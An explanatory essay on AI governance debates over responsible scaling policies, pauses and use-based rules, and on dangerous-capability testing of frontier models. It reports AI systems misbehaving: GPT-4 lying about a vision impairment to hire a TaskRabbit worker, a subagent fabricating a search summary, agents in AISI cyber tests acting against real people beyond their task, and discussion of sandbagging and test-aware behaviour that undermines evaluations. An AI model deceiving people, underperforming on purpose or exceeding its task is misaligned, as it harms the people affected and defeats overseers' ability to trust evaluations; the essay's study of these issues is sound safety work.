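The objection that regulators lack expertise is harder to answer. A regulator that understands less than the companies it oversees will tend to rely on them for information and come to see things their way. Anderljung and colleagues recommended hiring more technical staff, consulting independent experts, and making officials wait before taking jobs in the industry. They admitted that an existing scheme that places technologists with members of Congress was unlikely to be enough. Officials could adopt standards from private bodies instead of writing the details themselves, but O'Keefe and colleagues noted that industry employees are heavily represented in those bodies.

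Safety cases also require expertise in government. The developer, which knows most about its model, chooses and explains the precautions, but officials must then judge whether a long technical argument is sound. Buhl and colleagues warned that regulators might develop less expertise if they no longer had to work out adequate practices themselves. They suggested first requiring developers to submit safety cases without giving officials the power to block a release. Officials could then practise on real cases and gain stronger powers later if the evidence showed serious danger. Until then, a company could still release its model even if officials found its safety case unconvincing.

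## The case against making standards the priority

People who argued over company policies, committee standards and licences mostly agreed that better rules for developing AI were worth the effort, but some critics disagreed. One group thought frontier AI development was already too dangerous to continue, and that promising to stop later made it harder to stop now. A very different group thought rules for building models distracted from what companies and governments were already doing with AI.

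### Stopping now and stopping later

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for an immediate six-month pause, which would begin regardless of test results. A responsible scaling policy contains a conditional pause, in which the developer keeps building until a test shows that a model needs protections the company doesn't have, and then stops until it has them.

An immediate pause and a conditional pause can end on the same terms, because someone who wants to stop now may be willing to resume once developers can show that it is safe. They differ while safety is still uncertain. Suppose a company tests a new model and finds no sign that it could help someone make a weapon, but its testers think there is a one in five chance that they missed something. Under a conditional pause, the company can train a larger model because it has not reached its limit, while under an immediate pause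 it has to wait for better evidence.

Supporters of a conditional pause saw advantages in stopping later. Safety researchers would have more capable models to study during the pause, and the public would probably accept a longer one once the danger was easier to see. A conditional pause was also easier to ask for, because no company had to stop anything it was already doing. The risk is that the pause begins too late or not at all, because the tests miss the danger or a company finds reasons to discount the results.

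### Why a conditional promise might be too weak

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) made the case against responsible scaling policies to the governments about to meet at Bletchley Park. Both worked at the campaign group Control AI. They quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, who thought "responsible scaling" sounded like a term from the lobbyists who had coined "clean coal".

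Miotti and Wasil mainly objected to where responsible scaling policies put the burden of proof. In most dangerous industries, a company has to show that its plans are safe, but under these policies development continues until a test shows that a model is dangerous. They thought this made no sense for a risk of extinction, since clear evidence might come too late to act on. Anthropic had partly anticipated the problem by setting its tests to trigger before a model became dangerous, and its early guess at ASL-4 required evidence that a model was safe. For less capable models, though, Anthropic could continue as long as the tests found no danger.

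They also pointed out that many of the protections did not exist. Anthropic admitted that it did not know what an ASL-4 model would require, so a test might identify a dangerous model without anyone knowing how to make it safe. In *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, a 2023 dialogue between Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, and the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, a participant called Anthropic's policy an "IOU" on the most important questions. METR answered that a developer that did not know how to make such a model safe would have to stay paused, indefinitely if necessary.

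That answer depends on the company actually stopping. Nobody outside the company could force it to stop, and METR's escape clause let it decide when its rivals were reason enough to continue.

Anthropic's policy specified when training would pause and what had to happen before it resumed. Miotti and Wasil therefore overstated their case when they wrote that such policies did not require a company to specify how it would respond to a dangerous model. They could have argued more convincingly that nothing obliged other companies to be as specific.

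Instead of company promises, they wanted an international institution, which they called MAGIC, to be the only place in the world allowed to build the most advanced AI. Everyone else would face rules based on the computing power used in training:

- Above a *moratorium threshold*, nobody outside MAGIC could train a model.
- Between a lower *danger threshold* and the moratorium threshold, a developer would need to give a regulator positive evidence that its model was safe.
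- Below the danger threshold, nothing would change.

They recommended a ban on anything above 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Anderljung and colleagues had suggested a threshold a hundred times higher, above which licensing might begin. MAGIC would also keep a "kill switch" for emergencies, and regulators would hold drills to see how quickly they could halt a training run or withdraw a model from use.

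The middle tier would need better tests than company policies do, because showing that a model is safe is harder than finding one dangerous ability. Miotti and Wasil could accept this, since a developer that could not produce the evidence would not build the model.

To show that the public would support such limits, they cited YouGov polling in which 82% of respondents preferred to slow AI development and 74% wanted policy to prevent superhuman AI. Some of the polling came from their own organisation. The results suggest that people were worried, but someone who wants AI to slow down may not agree to freeze it at the level of ChatGPT, or to accept what that might cost the chip industry.

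### What a pause would have to cover

Karnofsky agreed with more of this than his work on company policies might suggest. In *We're not ready*, he wrote that if it were up to him, "the world would pause now". He thought that if developers built sufficiently advanced systems soon and on roughly the current path, the chance of a world run by misaligned AI (AI with aims its makers did not intend) was between 10% and 90%. He also saw a more than 10% chance that transformative AI would arrive within a few years, which he thought was too soon for adequate protections because good enough security alone could take years to build.

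He envisioned a global pause, backed by regulation, that would cover larger models, better algorithms and the production of advanced chips. Development would resume in small steps when the risk of each step was negligible, and the whole process might take decades.

He was much less sure about the pause that campaigners were likely to get. One country might stop while researchers moved to another. A law might ban large training runs but let companies keep improving algorithms and stockpiling chips, so that progress would be extremely fast once the ban ended. If enforcement relied on honesty, only the careful developers would stop.

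His view of a pause depended on its details. He thought a US law banning training runs above the current level would probably be good if it had broad public support and lasted until scientists could convincingly limit the risk. He thought this would hold even if enforcement was weak at first and the law did nothing about chips. He expected a pause by executive order to do harm if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. He held both opinions with low confidence.

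Christiano similarly thought a lasting, enforced global pause that included chip production would reduce the risk by more than company policies could, but he didn't want it to be the only option. If Western countries alone paused while chips kept improving, he argued, developers might catch up very quickly afterwards, and some of the work would move to places with looser rules. One critic replied that the research group AI Impacts had found no historical precedent for such a rapid catch-up.

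Christiano also described an option between a company promise and a worldwide halt. Governments that shared his assessment of the risk could require more protection before anyone trained a model larger than any existing one, or limit how fast effective compute could grow. Either rule would often slow development in practice, without first requiring proof that a model was dangerous.

Karnofsky preferred to start with conditional pauses because he hoped, as METR did, that they could unite a broad coalition of people who disagreed about the danger. The coalition might include people who thought the risks were far-fetched, people who expected safety research to keep up, and people who cared most about keeping the United States ahead of other countries. He added that agreeing to some conditions for a pause did not rule out adding others later.

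### The charge of false reassurance

Critics feared that this coalition would form around the wrong message. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), Connor Leahy, who ran the AI company Conjecture, and a co-author who signed only as Gabe accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its beliefs. They wrote that many safety researchers privately thought all progress towards AGI should stop, but were far louder in supporting responsible scaling. When the two asked politicians and investors to back a halt, the politicians and investors replied that most experts disagreed and that there was an acceptable way to continue.

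Leahy and Gabe blamed the new policies for this. They complained that Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the extreme end of an extreme position, while METR had called its own proposal a "pragmatic middle ground". They called the result "safety-washing", meaning that companies could keep scaling and still look responsible.

A commenter cited the May 2023 Senate hearing as an example of this reticence. A senator asked Sam Altman about his earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and Altman talked about jobs. After another witness pointed out that he had not named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". The same commenter said that Amodei, who had put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10–25% on a podcast, did not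 give the Senate that figure.

Readers disputed whether any of this amounts to lying. A commenter named Daniel replied that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15 if that is what they think they can get, as long as they don't conceal their preference for $20. Another reader suspected that many of the people Leahy and Gabe accused simply disagreed with them. The two had challenged Christiano by name to state his position, and he happened to publish it the same day. Karnofsky published his the same month.

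But officials can be falsely reassured without anyone lying. A busy official who hears that the leading companies have safety policies may reasonably conclude that the problem is under control. Campos complained that defenders repeatedly answered objections to a real policy by describing an ideal one. An official could easily confuse the two.

Karnofsky accepted that governments might treat company policies as sufficient, or simply copy them into law, but he thought the risk was fairly low. If there was strong political support for going further, he argued, officials would treat the industry's policies as a minimum. If there wasn't, rules that included conditional pauses would be better than nothing. This argument takes the level of political support as given, so it does not really address Leahy and Gabe's worry that the policies themselves would weaken that support.

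Christiano expected voluntary policies to make regulation more likely, and did not see them as a substitute for it. He based this expectation partly on conversations with people who knew more about policy than he did. His judgement was reasonable, but neither he nor his critics had much evidence in 2023 about how governments would respond.

His estimate that very good policies might cut the risk tenfold helps show why the two sides gave such different advice. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if nobody does anything, 2% if companies adopt very good policies, and 1% under a proper global pause. A campaign for company policies that succeeds half the time leaves an average risk of 11%. A campaign for a pause would have to succeed nearly half the time to do better, and few people in 2023 would have predicted that rate of success.

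Now suppose that real policies, with vague limits and an escape clause, reduce the risk only from 20% to 16%. The campaign for them leaves an average risk of 18%, and the campaign for a pause needs to succeed only a little more than one time in ten to do better. The choice depends heavily on how much protection real policies provide. People can also campaign for both, unless one campaign undermines the other, which Leahy and Gabe said was happening.

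### A pause with the conditions filled in

Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had answered Campos, thought the pause campaign had no clear policy to offer. In *RSPs are pauses done right*, published on 14 October 2023, he argued that anyone who wanted a pause must have some idea of what should end it, and should press companies and governments to write that condition into their policies. In his view, campaigners with no such condition wanted a stop rather than a pause, which he considered unrealistic for the time being. He thought even a stop would be easiest to achieve through a policy with thresholds that were impossible to meet. Hubinger disclosed that he had helped draft Anthropic's policy.

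He described one way this could go well:

1. Companies promise to stop scaling when a model shows particular abilities, and to resume only when they meet particular safety targets.
2. At first, they rely on showing that their models could not take control from people even if they tried.
3. Their policies say openly that nobody knows how to show that a more capable model would be safe.
4. Governments turn the policies into binding law while researchers work on that gap.
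5. If researchers learn to understand a model's internal workings well enough to rule out hidden bad intentions, the law requires developers to pass tests based on that understanding. If they don't, development stays blocked.

The plan relies on a distinction between two kinds of test. A capability evaluation checks whether a model could do something if it tried, and Hubinger believed that careful testers could make these reliable. A safety evaluation checks whether the model would try, and nobody knew how to do that reliably. He was therefore content to leave an explicit blank in the policies for safety evaluations.

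Hubinger also thought early successes would help campaigners win more later, just as presidents who get bills through Congress tend to gain influence. Companies and governments give up future profits more readily than present ones, so they would accept strict conditions for models that did not exist yet. And if 80% of companies had committed to a standard while the rest went ahead without it, governments would easily see what to do.

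One reader of *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that people under pressure for results might fill the blank with "the appearance of understanding rather than understanding itself". They would measure what they knew how to measure, and might forget how much they did not know. The reader thought concrete requests were useful only if they were the right ones.

A reviewer who revisited the post in early 2025 thought its title was wrong about voluntary policies, though it might be roughly right about policies enforced by international regulation. The reviewer no longer saw a likely way for 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies if powerful AI arrived soon. Hubinger replied that government action had been a central step in his plan. It had, but this means his comparison with a pause holds only if governments act.

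The dispute resumed in 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it did so because it now thought some commitments made sense only if other companies matched them. Habryka estimated that the strategy of evaluations and conditional commitments had taken around 60% of the field's talent and money, and called it a huge waste. METR staff disagreed, saying that only two or three METR employees had left full-time technical safety jobs to join. Karnofsky conceded that political will had fallen well short of his hopes, which undermined some of the original aims of responsible scaling, but he thought this shortfall counted even more against the campaign for an immediate pause.

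### Rules for uses instead of models

The other group of critics focused on harms that don't require a frontier model. Suppose an employer uses software built on an ordinary language model, and it wrongly rejects qualified applicants. Anthropic's 2023 policy covered only catastrophes, so the developer could follow it fully without helping those applicants. A rule about hiring could require the employer to test the software for bias, explain its decisions and let people appeal, regardless of how old or new the underlying model was.

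On this view, talk of extreme risk takes up time and attention that lawmakers could spend on such rules. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, wrote that safety concerns had "completely hijacked" popular and policy discussions of AI that September. By Sinha's count, this had happened at least once a year since the open letter of 2023. Sinha objected equally to predictions of utopia, because they too encourage people to think of computer systems as independent minds, which misdirects public concern.

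The people giving the warnings may also have their own interests. *AI Risks* (2023), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, described rival factions who each presented their outlook as the only enlightened one. Some were motivated by business revenue and others by national security. The essay warned that lawmakers who missed the subtext might also miss the real consequences of what they were being asked to do.

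Development rules can protect the largest companies, as Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged about licences. A leading company can help to write the rules and is likely to propose what it already does. If the rules restrict the release of model weights, people who would have run a free model have to buy access from a company that helped to write the rules.

Rules about uses can favour large companies too. A firm that sells hiring software is often much smaller than the developer of the underlying model, and a law that regulates only the use puts the whole cost of compliance on the smaller firm.

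Another argument for regulating uses is technical. During most of its training, a language model only learns to predict text from a fixed collection of data and cannot act on the world. It becomes dangerous when someone gives it tools, a goal and access to other systems. A regulator could therefore require secure facilities and a clear separation between training, testing and release, and concentrate on release. Karnofsky replied in 2023 that thieves could take a model before its release, and that nobody could be confident about what even the next generation of systems couldn't do. A trained model might also need only a little extra software to become a capable agent. Both sides agreed that security during training mattered, and it was a large part of what the development standards required.

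### Resilience

A more recent version of this criticism takes advanced AI more seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued against treating AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species. They compared it to electricity and the internet, which they considered normal technologies even though both transformed society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stressed that "normal" did not mean mundane or predictable.

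Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan developed this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* in November 2026, when they announced a new research organisation. They expected AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but thought people and organisations would change more slowly and so limit how fast AI transformed society. If AI greatly speeds up drug discovery, for example, patients still have to wait for clinical trials. Kapoor and colleagues wanted researchers to ask how to make the trials faster too.

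Kapoor and colleagues argued that some of the industry's strongest critics shared a mistaken assumption with its chief executives, that more capable AI would transform society more or less by itself. The executives welcomed this, while the critics concluded that slowing AI down was the main way to keep people safe. Kapoor and colleagues agreed that slowing down could provide valuable time, but they preferred a broad set of defences, including making models behave as intended. They thought resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, was the most neglected of these defences and should become central.

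They argue this partly because they expect very capable models to remain widely available. Suppose one company stops its model from helping people make biological weapons, and a year later anyone can download an equally capable model without that protection. The company's work has delayed the threat by a year. Measures that do not depend on the model, such as checking orders for synthetic DNA, watching for outbreaks and preparing vaccines, would help against users of either model.

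Besides asking for stricter rules on how AI is used, Kapoor and colleagues criticised people who treat existing professions and institutions as fixed and try to keep AI out of them. Their examples were resistance to self-driving cars that are safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Someone who wants to protect job applicants from bad software might agree with them about frontier models but disagree about much else.

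Resilience works best against harms that people can survive and learn from. A bank can reimburse customers after a fraud and improve its checks. But if an AI system escapes human control or someone releases a sufficiently deadly pathogen, there may be no chance to improve anything afterwards. Resilience also takes time to build, and a conditional pause could provide some of that time, so the two approaches are less opposed than they seem in the argument over priorities.

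Kapoor and colleagues accepted that AI might start to automate AI research and so speed up its own development. They planned to test for this regularly, because they saw a growing gap between how well AI systems did on tasks that are easy to check and how well they did on open-ended ones. In their first trials, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. They intended to repeat the trials each time the models improved, to get early warning of what AI might do to society.

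## Can tests show when a model has become dangerous?

Conditional pauses, licences and company policies all depend on someone noticing when a model has become dangerous. In 2023, ARC Evals made the best-known early attempt to detect this by testing whether models could replicate autonomously.

Beth Barnes said her team chose that ability because it was a step in many of the ways the next few generations of models might cause a catastrophe. In these scenarios, a model gained resources, copied itself and became hard to shut down. This could start with someone stealing the weights, or with an agent running unnoticed among the requests of a company's millions of customers. The team also thought models were likely to be able to replicate before they gained some worse abilities. For example, a model that can't make a small change to its own program without breaking it is probably not about to redesign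 itself. If a model failed at the basic steps of replication, the team could set aside many dangers at once.

The tests measured what a model could do, regardless of what it was willing to do. Barnes thought the models of early 2023 were safe only because they weren't capable enough to be dangerous. She said their refusals played no part in her confidence.

### The replication tests

A language model by itself only produces text. The testers therefore wrote a small program around it, known as scaffolding, which gave the model a goal, passed its commands to a server and returned the output. The model could run code, reason in writing, or hand a subtask to a fresh copy of itself. They then gave it jobs that a self-copying system would need to do, such as:

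- installing an open-source language model on a server
- renting another server and starting a copy there
- improving the code of its own scaffolding
- writing a convincing scam message
- hiring a person to do something it could not do itself

ARC Evals let the model carry out an action if it was safe and legal, and otherwise had a researcher simulate the result. If the model sent an email, for example, a researcher received it and replied according to the experiment's instructions. Researchers also simulated steps that would have required days of waiting.

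In one task, text-davinci-003, then one of OpenAI's most capable public models, had to change its scaffolding so that the prompt would show how much more text would fit. The model sensibly divided up the work and told a copy of itself to find where the code already dealt with this. The copy searched the file and got a blank result. It saved the result, checked it and got another blank, then claimed to have found matches and passed an invented summary back to the original. The model also repeatedly deleted the files it was running on. Barnes doubted that fine-tuning would be enough to fix all this, because the model kept confusing the server, the program and its own weights. But it got through the first few steps, and she could imagine a later model completing the rest.

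GPT-4 was more capable, but it did not pass either. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) described it as "ineffective" at replicating, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. According to the report, judging this reliably would require testing the final version and having ARC Evals do its own fine-tuning. OpenAI released the model before anyone had done either.

In one famous episode, GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit, an odd-job website, to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have a vision impairment. ARC Evals later published the whole exchange, which showed that a researcher had helped a good deal. The prompt told the model to hire someone and supplied an account, a false name and a debit card. The team had not yet built a browsing tool, so a researcher did the clicking and typed out what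 each page showed. When the model tried to give a CAPTCHA to another copy of itself, the researcher replaced that step with a reminder that the worker could solve it. The model came up with the lie about its eyesight without a hint. The attempt failed anyway, probably because the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the researcher entered the answer.

ARC Evals had deliberately allowed such hints, to explore abilities just out of reach of existing models. This is a good way to get early warning, but a standard with a pass mark has to specify how much help a tester may give. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) were stricter and intervened only to get around refusals. They built four agents and gave them 12 tasks, and the agents completed only the easiest. But Kinniment and colleagues expected fine-tuning to produce much more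 competent agents, and thought developers would need to test larger models during training.

Barnes acknowledged weaknesses in the method. It was costly and left room for a biased auditor, and a person had to invent the scam victims' replies and sometimes judge whether the model had completed a task. Testing for replication also missed some dangers entirely. A model might be very bad at running a server but know enough biology to help someone make a weapon, or it might gradually push millions of users towards the same opinion. She also worried that start-ups or criminals would copy the team's techniques for getting models to do dangerous things. By default the team didn't publish those techniques, which reduced the risk but made it hard for outsiders to judge how good the tests were.

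### Ability and inclination

The joint framework *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, May 2023) described a fuller set of tests. It listed nine dangerous capabilities, including self-proliferation, cyberattacks, deception, persuasion, acquiring weapons and building new AI systems.

Like Hubinger later that year, they distinguished tests of what a model can do from tests of what it is inclined to do, and they called the second kind alignment evaluations. For example, a model that can break into a company's network might or might not do so when its user asks only for a routine software update.

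Shevlane and colleagues proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if someone misused it or it was misaligned. This rule lets a developer act on capability tests alone, which helps because alignment is much harder to test. A capability test can check for one ability in one setting, but an alignment evaluation has to show that a model will behave well in situations its testers haven't thought of. For example, a chatbot's statement that it doesn't object to being shut down is weak evidence of what an agent would do if it had a real opportunity to prevent it.

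Shevlane and colleagues also advised developers to include easy tasks as well as hard ones, so that they can see progress before a model becomes dangerous. They recommended keeping some tests private because a developer could train a model to pass the public ones, which they compared to Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A model could also be trained on public tests by accident, if the questions ended up in its training data.

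Shevlane and colleagues considered evaluation necessary but not sufficient. GPT-3 had existed for many months before researchers showed that it performed significantly better when made to reason step by step, so people had been underestimating it. A model that can recognise a test might also behave well only during the test. They warned that developers who keep discarding models that fail may end up selecting training methods that produce models good at appearing safe.

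### What a run of failures proves

Suppose testers give a model the same task 20 times and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)<sup>20</sup>, which is about 5% when p is 14%. A model with a higher success rate would fail all 20 attempts less than 5% of the time, so the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 14%. After n failures and no successes, the bound is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup>.

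| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance that a model at the bound succeeds at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 95% |
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 100 | 3% | 26% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% |

The last column matters because most attackers can try again. Anthropic's 2023 policy also counted a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. A model that failed a task twenty times could therefore still be one that would usually pass under Anthropic's rule.

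OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports a real result of this kind. GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, completed some steps of the replication tasks but scored 0% across 100 trials. If all the trials had been attempts at a single task, the upper bound on its success rate would be 3%. But they covered several tasks, some of them simplified or with hints, so the 3% applies at best to the average over that mixture. GPT-4o also failed all ten trials on a selection of METR's machine learning tasks, which leaves an upper bound of 26%.

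The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent. If the model fails every time because its browsing tool is broken, testers learn little more from 100 attempts than from one. The bound also applies only to the model as the testers set it up. If a model succeeds 2% of the time with the testers' prompt and 40% with a better one, the testers have a 67% chance of seeing 20 failures in a row and reporting an upper bound of 14%. The 14% bound is correct for their prompt, but a skilled user with the better prompt would succeed at almost three times that rate.

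A model that deliberately underperforms causes a worse problem. It might be able to do the task nine times out of ten but fail whenever it detects a test. Running another thousand trials would then make the bound tighter and more misleading. Barnes proposed fine-tuning the model to do well on the task, since she thought only an extraordinarily capable model could resist the training. Testers could also save copies of the model throughout training and look for any skill that suddenly disappeared.

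Neither problem matters when a model succeeds. If it completes a task without help, it can do the task, however clumsy the prompt was. Tests are therefore much better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The policies of 2023 relied heavily on tests to show that models lacked dangerous abilities, because a company could keep scaling as long as its models kept failing the tests.

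### Biological risk: a threshold in the fog

Anthropic ran into this difficulty first with biological weapons. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because, Karnofsky later explained, it felt it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. Anthropic reported that by February 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. This left the company in what it called a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer point to failures as evidence of safety, but the passes did not show that the models were dangerous either.

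Quick tests can make a model look very helpful to beginners. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), people with little expertise answered biology questions and did computer-based tasks, some with language models and some with only the internet. The models raised their accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the average score rose from 5.1% to 27.7%. The one exception was a set of long-form virology tasks, on which the two groups did about equally well.

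Answering questions is very different from getting an experiment to work. Anthropic supported a trial in a real laboratory (a "wet lab") but did not name it. It may or may not be the largest published trial of this kind, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which recruited 153 people around Boston with hardly any laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The funders of the published trial included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which Anthropic belongs.

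The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to a group with language models and the internet, and 76 to a group with only the internet. The first group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in how to use language models. Participants then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Their five tasks together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one. They received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the results did not know which participants had used language models.

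| Result | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks (the main measure) | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The difference on the main measure is far too small to mean anything. The cell culture result narrowly missed statistical significance, though the group with models finished that task about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the work into 22 steps, that group was ahead on 21. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents for molecular cloning. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

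The trial was too small to show that the models were harmless. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but the actual rates were much lower. The 95% confidence interval on the main measure runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Even if the models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks suggested that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty range again included the possibility of no effect.

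Hong and colleagues also warned against treating their result as a worst case. Participants could have become better at using the models, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded a picture of their work. However, a real attacker would need to obtain the materials, set up a laboratory and join all the steps together, none of which the trial required.

Time was another problem. The trial ended in August 2025, and by the time the results appeared in February 2026, the companies had released better models. Anthropic had the same problem with its own laboratory studies, which took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

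The threshold led Anthropic to strengthen its own protections, because the company acted when it could no longer rule out the danger. But the threshold was much less useful for persuading anyone else. Karnofsky wrote in 2026 that it had been a mistake to imagine a single line that would come early enough for companies to stop before imposing serious risk but late enough that governments would probably respond. There could be a very wide gap between no longer having evidence that a model was safe and having convincing evidence that it was dangerous. This gap was one of Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy in February 2026.

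### Cyberattacks: a clearer result

Testing a model's ability to attack computers is easier. A tester can build a network, tell the model to break in, and check whether it did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation set up in 2023, runs such tests on simulated company networks called cyber ranges.

One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a small, weakly defended company and takes 32 steps to complete. In April 2026, AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. By counting steps, AISI could see that Opus 4.6 got halfway on average, which a pass-or-fail record would have missed.

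AISI then built harder ranges with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), its designers had analysed the likely threats to the network and reviewed its security, as a careful company would. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models took over the network in every completed run without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168.

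Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, counted 12 successes in 12 runs for the newer model. The earlier calculation, reversed, puts the lower bound on its success rate at about 78%. Weak prompting or a model that holds back would not undermine the bound here, since either would make the true rate higher.

The test still differed from a real attack. Nobody was defending the network while the models worked, and a setup error had given them more access at the start than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the result applies to someone who stole a model or got around its safeguards, not to an ordinary customer.

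OpenAI had set a threshold in advance for Critical, its top level of cyber risk. A model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended, critical real-world systems without human intervention. A model also reaches it if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out that the model had reached this level. AISI considered that its own results supported the Critical rating for both models.

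Zero Energy is mostly relevant to the second of these routes. For the first, the security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that success rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for Astra on challenges graded easy, from 15% to 30% on medium ones, and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenges in the top grade, Elite. Both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so how difficult human experts find a challenge is only a rough guide to how difficult a model will find it.

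Together, the two sets of results show a large and fast increase in ability, as well as something that neither model could yet do. They are much more informative than the biology trial. AISI could also repeat its test within months, whereas Hong and colleagues needed a summer and 153 volunteers to test one generation of models.

Realistic tests can do damage, as Shevlane and colleagues had warned. AISI gave agents internet access during a cyber evaluation because a real attacker would have it. In August 2026 it reported that, in a small number of runs, agents had used this access to take sustained action against real people, which their task did not involve. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted internet access, began monitoring runs in real time and reconsidered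 its test design. By 1 October it was able to resume most of the paused tests. The restrictions probably make the tests a little less like real attacks, so the results may slightly understate what a model could do.

### When a model suspects a test

Shevlane and colleagues' worry about models that recognise a test was mostly theoretical in 2023. By 2026 there was evidence that some models often considered whether they were being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

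The model's suspicion that it was being tested makes its good behaviour in the evaluation weaker evidence, because it may behave that way everywhere or only when it suspects a test. The suspicion doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result, or that it deliberately failed anything. A model might also suspect a test during ordinary work, and then its suspicion would not help it tell tests from ordinary work.

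Alignment evaluations suffer most when a model suspects it is being tested, because they are supposed to show what it does when it believes the situation is real. A capability test can still work if the model is somewhat suspicious, since testers can fine-tune the model or offer it strong reasons to succeed. They can also read the reasoning the model writes as it works to see whether it is planning to fail. AISI warned that this kind of oversight was getting harder too, because several of the properties that let monitors follow what an AI system is doing were weakening.

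In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, which describes a different obstacle. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, counted in hours of work by a skilled person. On METR's mostly software tasks, the time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and had been doubling roughly every 3.6 months. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours by the time of publication.

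Measuring performance on tasks of that length is expensive because someone has to write tasks that take a specialist more than three working days, then pay several specialists to do them for comparison with the model. METR also found that models usually matched or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation tasks. Once that happens, testers learn little from a higher score on the same tasks about how much more the model can do. Models were also improving on tasks that are hard to score, such as those with no single right answer, but testers have to rely on judgement for those, as ARC Evals did in 2023.

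### Which thresholds people can measure

By December 2026, testers could tell fairly well whether a model had reached a threshold if the dangerous task took place on a computer, a program could check whether the model had succeeded, and the test could be repeated cheaply. Breaking into a network meets all three conditions, and so do many individual steps of autonomous replication. A policy can reasonably require a developer to have particular safeguards in place if its model takes over a particular kind of network in half its attempts. The threshold should be well below the level that worries people, because one model can fail every time and the next succeed every time, as happened on Zero Energy.

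Thresholds that depend on what a model adds to a person's abilities are much harder to measure. Nobody has yet agreed on a number for the substantial increase in biological risk that Anthropic's 2023 policy referred to, so a better trial would begin by choosing one. If it were a doubling of the 6.6% success rate that Hong and colleagues found with the internet alone, a standard calculation shows that the trial would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as they had. Easier tasks, with higher success rates, would need fewer people but would resemble a real attack less. Including some people with laboratory training and some who were already good at using AI would show whether the modest effect on beginners understates the danger from more capable attackers.

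Even that trial would test models that were out of date by the time it finished. Companies could partly solve this problem by repeating a smaller trial every few months with the same tasks, and by checking whether any quick test predicted the laboratory results. Developers could then use that test on new models between trials. Without such a test, they would have to keep applying safeguards before they knew whether the danger was real, as Anthropic did in 2025.

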